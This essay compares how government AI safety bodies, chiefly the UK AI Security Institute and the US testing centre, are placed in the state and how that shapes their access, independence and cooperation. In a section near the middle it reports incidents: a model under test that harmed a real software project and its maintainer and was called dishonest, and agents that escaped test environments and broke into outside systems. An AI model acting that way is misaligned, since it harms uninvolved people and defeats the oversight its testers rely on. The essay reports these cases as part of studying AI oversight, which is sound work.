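# How the institutional form of national AI safety bodies shapes their authority and international cooperation

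## Three institutional forms and how to compare them

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when the UK hosted a summit of governments on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan set up a third in February 2024. By that autumn, seven jurisdictions had such a body or something close to one, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). These were the first three plus the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France.

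These bodies do similar work but hold very different positions within the state. Some are offices of a ministry, some belong to agencies or universities, and a few amount to an agreement among existing laboratories. This placement affects what companies will share with a body, what it may tell a foreign counterpart, and how easily a new minister can change its purpose.

### Why governments began to test AI themselves

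In late 2022 and early 2023, companies and a few nonprofit groups built up the field of safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things. Governments had almost no part in it. According to Araujo and colleagues, the independent evaluators could not keep pace with industry. Officials who wanted to know what a new model could do therefore had to rely mostly on what its developer told them. In the declaration they signed at Bletchley, governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and acknowledged that nobody fully understood what the most advanced models could do.

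In the summer of 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that a purely national response might fail even at home, because people can use and misuse a model across borders. One of its four proposals was an international AI Safety Project, which would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and advanced models to study. The paper warned that the project might not get enough access to the models, and that it might not be worth drawing safety researchers away from the leading companies. Governments built national bodies instead, which faced the same problem of getting access to models.

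A state body does have some advantages over a nonprofit here. A company that refuses a government's request has to consider that the next one may be backed by law. Other agencies may also share sensitive information with a state body that they would never give to outsiders. Araujo and colleagues offer both points as likely explanations of the institutes' early access, but they did not measure either.

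A typical test has four steps. First, a company lets the body's staff query a model, often before release (pre-deployment testing). The terms of access set how long the staff have and whether they see the model with its safeguards switched off. Second, the staff run the tests. The UK's early evaluations tested whether a model could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on its own in ways people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards. Third, the body reports to the company and sometimes publishes a shorter version. Fourth, it advises ministers and other agencies on what the results mean for them. Without legal powers, the body cannot delay the release, whatever it finds. The company controls access, and a minister or a host agency can usually influence the report and the advice.

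### Government units, arm's-length institutes and research consortia

A government unit is legally part of a ministry or the executive, and ministers or their equivalents direct it. The standard example is the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal powers over companies.

An arm's-length institute, or the body that hosts it, has public funding and its own management, and ministers do not direct the institute day to day. Japan, for example, placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a body under the economy ministry.

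In a research consortium, several existing laboratories, universities or agencies share a programme without merging. In 2024, the Chinese AI Safety Network was a consortium of several Chinese organisations. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether the projects on its website were the network's own or work its members would have done anyway, a question that applies to any consortium.

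Real bodies mix these forms. The US testing centre began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has its own director but belongs to the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, but it enforces a law as well as testing models. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) divides institutes into those within government departments and those independent of government, a split that is therefore too coarse for most of the cases.

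The political scientists Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002) draw a sharper line in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*. They count a body as a recipient of delegated power if it has its own grant of specialised public authority and elected officials do not manage it directly. It can have formal links to a ministry, so long as it is more than a department of a larger bureaucracy. On this definition, a government unit has received no delegated power, even if it has expert staff and its own name.

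Araujo and colleagues instead grouped the institutes by what they did. Their "first wave" was the UK, US and Japanese bodies, which were technical government institutions focused on the safety of advanced models and had no regulatory powers. They excluded the EU AI Office because it regulates. They had too little information to place Singapore and Canada, and thought France might begin a second wave with more interest in innovation. They also regarded the lack of regulatory power as an advantage, since it kept the institutes small and out of political fights. The classification describes 2024 well, but the British and American bodies have since changed their names and mandates. It also puts a ministry unit and an agency-hosted institute in the same class, so it cannot show what difference institutional form makes.

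### Mandate, independence, information sharing and durability

A mandate states what a body is for. It can be set out in a statute, a decree, a ministerial announcement or just a web page, and the form determines who can change it. A minister can replace an announcement quickly, but only parliament can amend a statute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months.

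Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define political independence as the degree to which an agency makes its daily decisions without interference from politicians or consideration of their preferences. Formal independence is how much of this the legal texts provide, and actual independence is how much the agency has in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, give a checklist for formal independence: how long the head serves, who appoints and can dismiss the head, whether politicians can overturn decisions, where the budget comes from, and who controls staffing. To assess actual independence, they look at factors such as partisan appointments, political influence on the budget, and how often people move between the agency and politics or industry.

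Gilardi and Maggetti report almost no relation between formal independence and actual independence from politicians among 16 European regulators. Differences in the first accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in the second. Germany's financial regulator, for example, was freer than its statute implied, while Sweden's was less free. Hanretty and Koop studied agencies in seven sectors across 17 countries and found that formal independence does matter, together with the rule of law and the number of political actors who must agree before anything changes. However, they measure actual independence crudely, by how often an agency's head leaves within six months of a change of government and how quickly heads turn over in general. These measures capture dismissals but not informal pressure, such as a phone call. The smaller study covers so few regulators that the uncertainty around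 its estimate includes both a negative relation and a one-to-one match. The law probably does matter, but a body's statute alone is not enough to infer how it behaves.

Gilardi and Maggetti also ask about independence from the regulated industry, which matters more than usual for AI testing. Hanretty and Koop quote Maggetti's earlier remark that an agency cannot serve two masters, so one that is close to politicians should be distant from the firms. But an AI institute that relies on ministry funding, recruits from AI companies and needs their permission to test could depend on both.

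A comparison of information sharing should establish both what a body can obtain and what it may pass on. A company's consent often sets the limits of both. Public authorities usually share confidential information through an information gateway, a legal provision that lets one authority give it to another on stated conditions. A body without a gateway may be able to tell a foreign partner how it ran a test but not what the test found.

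Durability is whether an agreement survives a change of government, leader or interest. The record of older institutions is reassuring, but only for bodies with legally delegated powers. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, find that politicians often attack independent bodies but seldom take away their formal powers, and have frequently widened them. Politicians who do want to curb such a body tend to use controls they already have, as when the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, or they simply do not comply. A government unit has no delegated powers to remove, and its minister already has every control over it.

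### The power to compel, to publish and to be believed

Authority has several parts, and a body can hold one without the others. One part is the power to compel, which comes from statute and lets a body demand a model or a document, or order a company to act. The EU AI Office has a statutory basis, which the first-wave institutes lacked. Companies can withdraw their cooperation from the UK institute at any time, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, and the institute has no recourse.

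A body has the power to publish if it can release its findings without permission from the company or the minister. Published findings can hurt a company even if they have no legal force, because customers, insurers and legislators read them. But an institute that needs a company's consent to examine its models may be refused access to the next one if it publishes something embarrassing. A legal right to publish is therefore much less useful to a body that cannot also compel access.

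The power to be believed depends on skill, a record of accuracy, and independence from anyone who profits from the answer. Hanretty and Koop cite Daniel Carpenter's historical research on US agencies in the Progressive Era, which built reputations and broad networks of support and so gained real autonomy that statutes alone had not given them. An AI institute might do the same, but it would have to publish a good deal of work for outsiders to judge, which again raises the problem of consent.

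### Why ministers give power away

Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four reasons why politicians delegate to independent bodies. Such a body can make a promise more credible, supply expertise that politicians lack, handle detailed rule-making more efficiently, and take the blame for unpopular decisions. But it may also do things its creators dislike. Thatcher and Stone Sweet call its room for manoeuvre a "zone of discretion", meaning the powers it has received minus the controls that politicians keep. Every extra control makes unwelcome decisions less likely but removes some of the benefit of delegating.

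The need for expertise is a weak argument for independence, though it is the obvious one in AI. A ministry can hire specialists and set their goals, as many do, which is the point the former central banker Paul Tucker makes in *Unelected Power*, according to The American Interest's review of the book (2018). Independence instead solves the problem that politicians find it hard to make and keep long-term promises. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to break the promise before an election, so it gives a central bank control of interest rates. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, adds that governments delegate to protect their policies from their successors.

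Differences between sectors fit the argument about promises. Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators of utilities, where governments had to persuade private investors to enter a market, are markedly more independent than regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment. AI testing looks more like regulating medicines than regulating electricity. Most governments that set up AI institutes wanted knowledge, so it is not surprising that several put the experts inside or close to a ministry.

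Even so, AI testing involves a promise about how the findings will be used. A company that hands over an unreleased model wants assurance that a later minister will not use the findings in a trade dispute or pass them to a competitor. A foreign government that shares a result wants similar assurance. The people who hire the experts cannot credibly give that assurance if they can also redirect the experts' work at will.

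The standard objection to delegation is that it is undemocratic, because voters can remove a minister who gets things wrong but not the head of an agency. The agency's decisions also favour some people over others, so they are not merely technical. This is true even of testing bodies, which have to decide whether scarce staff test if models help with biological weapons or if they discriminate. Critics told the first institutes that their evaluations covered bias and fairness too thinly. The objection has limited force against a body that only advises, because ministers can ignore the advice, but it becomes serious once the body can stop a product from reaching the market.

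### When regulators deal with each other directly

National regulators often cooperate across borders without going through their foreign ministries, a practice the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter described in *The Real New World Order* (1997). They prefer a memorandum of understanding, a good-faith agreement that is not a treaty and involves neither the legislature nor the head of government. Her main example is the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers. Its 1988 rules on how much capital banks must hold were not formally binding, but its members put them into effect at home.

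Slaughter (2004), in *The Power and Legitimacy of Government Networks*, defines a government network as national officials who meet regularly to exchange information, coordinate their activity and adopt policies on common problems. In a regulator network, the members are technical authorities. Slaughter borrows the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's idea of "regulatory export", in which rules and practices spread through a network from one country to another. Enough regulatory export can bring national policies close enough together for a formal treaty later. The international network of AI safety institutes, which governments agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to launch, follows the same model.

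Critics raise a stronger form of the democratic objection against networks. Slaughter (2004), in *A Just World Order*, sets out the complaint that regulators who meet privately abroad escape the public scrutiny they face at home, and that such meetings favour rich countries because those countries have the experts. She replies that many societies deliberately insulate central bankers from politics, so it is odd to demand more political control when they talk to their foreign counterparts. She also wants networks to be more visible, but concedes that openness gives organised interests a way to influence them. In AI testing, commercial secrecy would also limit how open networks could be.

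Whether networks work is a separate dispute. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, argues that regulators answer to interests at home and cannot trade a concession in one field for a gain in another. Networks therefore do well where interests already converge, as in smoothing the review of international mergers, and badly where somebody has to lose or rules have to be enforced. A response on Opinio Juris (2009) defends networks by listing achievements such as bank capital rules, mutual recognition in drug regulation and accounting standards. Both sides cite the bank rules as evidence. By Verdier's account, the rules did raise capital levels in the early 1990s, but banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators and the Committee could do little about it. That supports Verdier's narrower point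 that a network can produce an agreement without being able to hold its members to it. For AI institutes, no country loses much by agreeing on a shared testing method, but a bad result for one country's leading company is the kind of case in which Verdier would expect a network to do badly.

### Four expectations

The theory and the older evidence suggest four expectations about AI safety bodies, each of which the record could contradict.

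1. A ministry unit gains access and secrets fast, but a minister can redirect it overnight. Companies want good relations with the people who may write their rules, and other parts of government trust a colleague more readily than an outsider. A unit that kept its mandate and its foreign agreements through a hostile change of government would count against this.

2. Statutory power makes access less dependent on goodwill, but it is slow to build. Legislators have to pass the law, and then officials have to write procedures and recruit people able to use it. The EU's AI Act phases in its obligations over three years. If companies give volunteers and enforcers the same access, the power adds little.

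3. An arm's-length host protects findings but weakens the body's pull on firms and foreign governments. The host's management stands between the testers and a minister who dislikes a result. It also stands between the testers and the minister's influence, and a company has less reason to please an agency that will have no say in the next law.

4. A consortium shares methods well and confidential results badly. Its members can publish a test together and each go home with a copy. A confidential result is harder, because every member has its own employer, lawyers and security rules, and a company that trusts one laboratory has not agreed to trust the rest.

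## The UK AI Security Institute: a testing body inside government without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the longest-running test of the first expectation, that a unit inside a ministry gains access quickly and that a minister can redirect it just as quickly. It has worked under three prime ministers and changed its name once, and the department that created it no longer exists. Parliament has never given it the power to make a company hand over a model.

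### From taskforce to Security Institute

The institute began as a government taskforce on advanced AI and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its founding document is a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers presented it to Parliament, but a policy paper creates no legal powers, and a later minister can replace it with another.

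The paper gave the institute three jobs: to test advanced systems, to do basic research on safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. The department admitted that tests might miss some of what a model could do, or fail to show that its safeguards worked. This is a scientific reason for keeping the institute out of release decisions, separate from any political wish to be lenient with the companies.

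Early tests were to cover harms to society, including biased outputs and discrimination, as well as misuse, safeguards and loss of control.

In February 2025 the government narrowed this list. Peter Kyle, then science secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) announced the change in a press release on 14 February. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Security may well have dominated the institute's work from the start, but its written remit was wider, since the founding paper put biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things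 to test.

Kyle also added a new team, which would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would test models from any country, whether or not their developers had published them for download.

A press release and a statement were enough to do all this, which is consistent with the first expectation. But the core work, testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks, continued through the changes of party in 2024, name in 2025 and prime minister in 2026. Andy Burnham, the current Labour prime minister, has praised his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak for founding the institute. No incoming government has been hostile to the institute, however, so its survival is weak evidence about what a hostile one could do.

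### Leadership, staff and money since the department's abolition

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ceased to exist in the summer of 2026, around the time Burnham took office. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister there, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July. He holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and attends Cabinet, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

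Official pages do not make clear which department the institute formally belongs to. On 30 November its website still placed it in the abolished department, while the Cabinet Office had been issuing the announcements about its leaders and tests. The institute does not seem to have lost any influence as a result, and it may now be closer to the centre of government than before.

The institute's website lists Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as its directors. Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, gives his title as Chief Strategy Officer and says he was head of safety in the original taskforce. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that both were appointed in August 2026, when the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

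The most detailed official description of the organisation is a June 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*. It describes about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, and calls them the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security. The director handles policy, national security and operations, while a chief research officer of equal rank handles the science. The advertised salary for the director was £100,000 to £162,500, and the government expected the director to stay for three years, though this was not binding on either side.

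The institute's budget is harder to establish because the government gave no separate figure for it. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the Budget had provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. That sum has to cover the testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it gives little indication of how much testing the government will fund.

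### Getting models without the power to demand them

The institute tests unreleased models because their developers let it. They have several reasons to do so, and the most important is probably the institute's skill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers would generally rather learn of a flaw privately from a government tester than have an attacker expose it.

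The state also has information that companies lack. To judge whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer needs to know which steps are hard and what information is already easy to find, and much of that knowledge is secret. The founding paper argued that only governments could run tests of this kind. Being inside government helps the institute here, because an outside laboratory would need special permission to see the same material.

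Written agreements, such as the AI Security Institute's expanded research memorandum with Google DeepMind, set out what each side expects. When Kyle renamed the institute, the government's press release included a developer's promise to keep working closely with it. Such promises make cooperation more regular, but a company can abandon them without breaking the law.

The institute's work depends on having staff whom developers respect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and they point to the help it received with urgent and specialist recruitment from the Civil Service Commission, which oversees government hiring. Staffing is still a weak point. If the technical staff left for better-paid jobs, developers would have less reason to cooperate, and the institute has no legal power to compel them.

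The prime minister's contact with AI companies also helps the institute. In the last days of November 2026, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of AI progress, and he planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. Few companies would want to have that conversation just after refusing to let the institute test their models.

In a 2024 report, the House of Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, because they regarded refusal as a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley. Public naming is about the strongest sanction a voluntary system has, and it depends on ministers being willing to embarrass a company whose next model they also want access to.

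Access came under strain again in 2026, this time because the US asked developers to withhold models from British testers. On 12 October the government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The institute may therefore need the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the developer's.

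### What the testing has produced

The institute has published what it describes as the first government assessment of trends in frontier AI, in which it found models surpassing expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cyber security. It has also published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. Researchers in many countries now use Inspect, its free software framework for running evaluations. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams to study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend.

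The institute recently compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with that of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the government may therefore have less than half a year before anyone can download something similar.

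The institute did not need a developer's permission to test those open models. It therefore has more freedom to examine models and publish its findings when they are already public than before their release, when a warning would be most useful.

The effect of the private testing is hard to judge. "Dozens of vulnerabilities" could mean dozens of trivial flaws or a few very serious ones, and the figure does not show whether any company delayed a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri take it from the science department's annual report, and the claim that the institute has "driven concrete safety improvements" comes from the institute's own job advertisement. The adoption of Inspect and the publication in *Science* are better evidence of quality, because outsiders chose to use Inspect and reviewed the published research. The developers' continued cooperation also suggests that they find the tests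 useful, though they might be cooperating for political reasons.

### Independence from ministers and from companies

AISI scores poorly on Gilardi and Maggetti's checklist for formal independence. Its director is a civil servant with no protected term, its funding comes from ministers, and it makes no binding decisions. Civil service rules require the government to recruit on merit through open competition, which protects candidates against favouritism, but these rules don't stop the government from giving the institute instructions.

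Leadership turnover, which Hanretty and Koop used as a sign of political influence, is ambiguous evidence here. The institute's director changed within weeks of a change of prime minister, which would suggest political influence by their measure. But Beaumont was only interim director, and the government had advertised the permanent job before Burnham took office.

The careers of the institute's leaders show its close relationship with ministers. De Zoete was the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, when the government created the institute, and an adviser in the science department until August 2026 (official biography, *Henry De Zoete*). The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted in 2025 to run AI policy in the department, a job that included responsibility for the institute. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while she was the institute's chief technology officer,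 and she reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both jobs in September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*).

This arrangement gets technical findings to the prime minister very quickly. It also means some of the people who judge the evidence helped make the policy that the evidence might discredit.

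Members of this small circle also have ties to industry. Leung once led governance work at OpenAI, and de Zoete has invested in over a hundred start-ups. Neither fact shows that the institute has favoured anyone, and a body that refused to hire people from the industry would struggle to understand it. But MPs have started to worry about the circle as a whole. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the prime minister's AI adviser, planned to go on chairing ARIA, a public research funding body, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to this in a September 2026 letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance*. AISI was not involved, but it recruits from the same pool and has no statute that sets rules on such conflicts.

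The institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and their letter is the best recent evidence of the institute's standing. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. Their main conclusion was that, on the current course, capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this "highly uncertain". They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof these would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human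 control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham received the letter on a Sunday. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and the government published the whole letter that afternoon. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Few technical bodies of 200 people can get a prime minister's attention this fast, which is an advantage of being inside government.

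However, the letter became public because Burnham asked for it to be published. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he was already preparing to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, so the warning suited his plans. The warning could still be right, and its wording is more careful than one would expect if it had been written to please him. But a prime minister could have kept an unwelcome warning private, and the public would have had no way of knowing about it.

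### Who investigates the tester

In an accident during one of the institute's tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and was running it with its cyber safeguards off. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

Both parties to the test published accounts in October. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved as it did. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was real and unconnected with the test, although when asked separately it often described such an attack as harmful. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

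These findings are useful, and the institute deserves credit for publishing something so uncomfortable. But they mostly concern the model. They leave open whether the institute took enough care when it connected a model without its usual safeguards to the internet. Neither party is a disinterested judge of that, because the institute would be assessing its own precautions and Anthropic, which built the model, has an interest in good relations with a government tester.

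A very similar incident at a company was handled differently. In the same month, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. Onwurah asked the government whether its rules for reporting such incidents were adequate. Critics of AI companies who want an independent check on a developer's account usually point to a body like AISI. When AISI itself causes the incident, the obvious candidates to check its account are its own minister, who is responsible for the institute, or a parliamentary committee, which can ask questions but has few technical staff to check the answers.

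The government could fix this without giving the institute any new powers. After a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham ordered an investigation and asked for an expert-led review that would draw lessons for other departments. He could order a similar review for accidents in state testing. In October the government also promised to look at ways to identify and report AI incidents and near misses. A reporting duty that covered companies but exempted the government's own testers would be hard to defend after what happened in July.

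### The argument for powers in law

Two parliamentary committees called for major changes to AI law in the autumn of 2026. The report more relevant to the institute is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs admire the institute, and they mainly want to back voluntary cooperation with law rather than replace it.

They begin by claiming that the most capable models are advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. Their evidence includes recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. In its own letter eleven days later, the institute supported a cautious version of the claim.

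They also argue that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure when something goes wrong, or action when the government and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. This is the strongest part of their case. The refusals reported in 2024 and the trouble in 2026 support the point about access. The point about disagreement hardly needs evidence, because if the institute thought a model was dangerous and its developer did not, the developer would decide what to do.

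The third step is the judgement that, in a democracy, a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. Private companies also routinely decide how much risk to impose on the public, but they usually do so within safety laws, and the committee's complaint is that Britain has no such framework for frontier AI.

From these claims the MPs conclude that Parliament should legislate, and they list ten gaps in the current system. Half of them concern what the state can find out:

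- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- no duty to provide evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Britain also has weak controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards against irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. It has no definition of unacceptable harm and lacks adequate routes to compensation.

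Parliament could give the institute a right of access to models and still leave it a testing body, because access would provide information rather than control. A power to halt deployment would make whoever held it a regulator. The committee's summary separates these roles, with research institutions informing decisions and the government making them.

The committee's remedies are limited because, as it acknowledges, most advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but the company might then keep the model out of the country, and Britain would have to weigh the lost business against the lost information. A ban would do even less about open-weight models, which people can download from anywhere. The MPs therefore call for both domestic law and an international convention,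 and they accept that none of their remedies would be enough alone.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion after an inquiry that held ten evidence sessions and looked mainly at harm to equality, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It found that many regulators had some responsibility for AI but no single body coordinated them, and it called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Its proposals would ban the most dangerous uses of AI, apply stricter rules to riskier ones, and hold the companies that build the systems responsible as well as those that use them. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, summed up the proposal as an oversight body "with teeth".

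The institute gave up much of this work in 2025. Kyle told Parliament then that other teams in his department would deal with bias and discrimination, but that department no longer exists. The two committees' requests therefore overlap but differ. The business committee is worried about who can stop a dangerous model, and the human rights committee about who helps a person whom an ordinary AI system has treated unfairly. One regulator could try to do both jobs, but the two jobs need different staff and powers.

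### Why ministers have kept testing voluntary

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and that year's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, included a similar commitment. The government had still not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power either.

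Narayan (2026) gave the fullest defence of the government's approach in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to act on them. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in mills had failed because nobody could enforce them, and that even four inspectors were a start.

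It is a good example, but it supports his critics at least as well. The mill inspectors had laws to enforce, while AISI has experts but no law. Britain had the reverse problem in the 1820s, when it had laws but lacked the experts.

Narayan's stronger argument was that capable models spread openly across borders and no country can deal with them alone. The government also has one recent success, as the institute was testing the latest models again by October without any new statute. The government has not ruled out legislation and plans to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could cover serious AI incidents and the loss of control over autonomous systems. But Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said after a hearing on 13 October that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or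 when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). For now, the government relies mostly on requests, such as Narayan's message to developers that could not control a model's risks, "do not release the system", which the institute has no power under British law to enforce.

A better argument for the current arrangement is that an evaluator should not also be an enforcer. Companies are likely to show more to a tester that cannot punish them. The tester can also publish that a result is uncertain, whereas a regulator eventually has to approve or reject a model. A body that has approved a model also has a reason to play down problems that emerge later, because they make its approval look careless.

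These are good reasons not to turn AISI into a regulator, but much weaker reasons for having no regulator at all. They also leave open whether AISI should have its own statute, which could give its director a fixed term and a right to publish warnings without giving the institute power over companies.

Separating the regulator from the institute also has drawbacks. A new regulator would have to compete for technical staff with the institute and with AI companies that pay more than either. If it relied on the institute's tests instead, companies would soon realise that anything they showed the institute could reach the regulator, and they would be less candid. Parliament would have to decide which findings the institute may pass on and which it must, and developers would consider those rules carefully before agreeing to another voluntary test.

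## The US testing centre: one office, three names and a changing mandate

Unlike the UK institute so far, the US centre has had to serve a government hostile to its original purpose. It has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, since 2023. In that time the executive branch has renamed it twice and given it a new mandate and a quick succession of leaders. Congress had little role in these changes because no statute established the centre.

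### From safety to "super intelligence"

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Such an order directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry, records an initial budget of $10 million and the appointment of Elizabeth Kelly as director in February 2024. In a strategy document that May, the institute argued that the benefits of AI depend on its safety, which in turn depends on science.

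Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute kept its name until June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

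The second renaming seems to have changed little else. The mandate on NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the centre's web page from spring 2026, opens in the same way as the one on the current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Both make the centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. The current page goes on to list six jobs:

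- writing guidelines on security and helping industry to develop voluntary standards
- making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- assessing American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition
- looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
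- coordinating tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
- representing American interests abroad

The last job includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A foreign institute that shares a worrying result with the centre therefore has reason to consider what else the centre might do with it, since the centre's duties include arguing against foreign regulation. This does not rule out technical cooperation, and the centre has done joint work with the UK institute.

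The centre also has to promote the industry it tests. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, starting with the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The centre's conflict is milder because it does not regulate anyone, but a bad test result could still slow the adoption it is supposed to encourage.

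These changes support the expectation that a minister can redirect a government unit, though the first renaming came more than four months after Trump's return. Tests for cyber and biological risks continued through both renamings, as they did in Britain, but safety was no longer treated as the centre's reason for existing.

### Agreements with five developers

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* links the work to national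 security.

The centre renegotiated its earlier partnerships with companies to match the Commerce Secretary's directives, CDO Magazine reports. The companies had made their original agreements with a safety institute, and they agreed to new ones when the government's priorities changed, evidently because they still wanted good relations with Washington.

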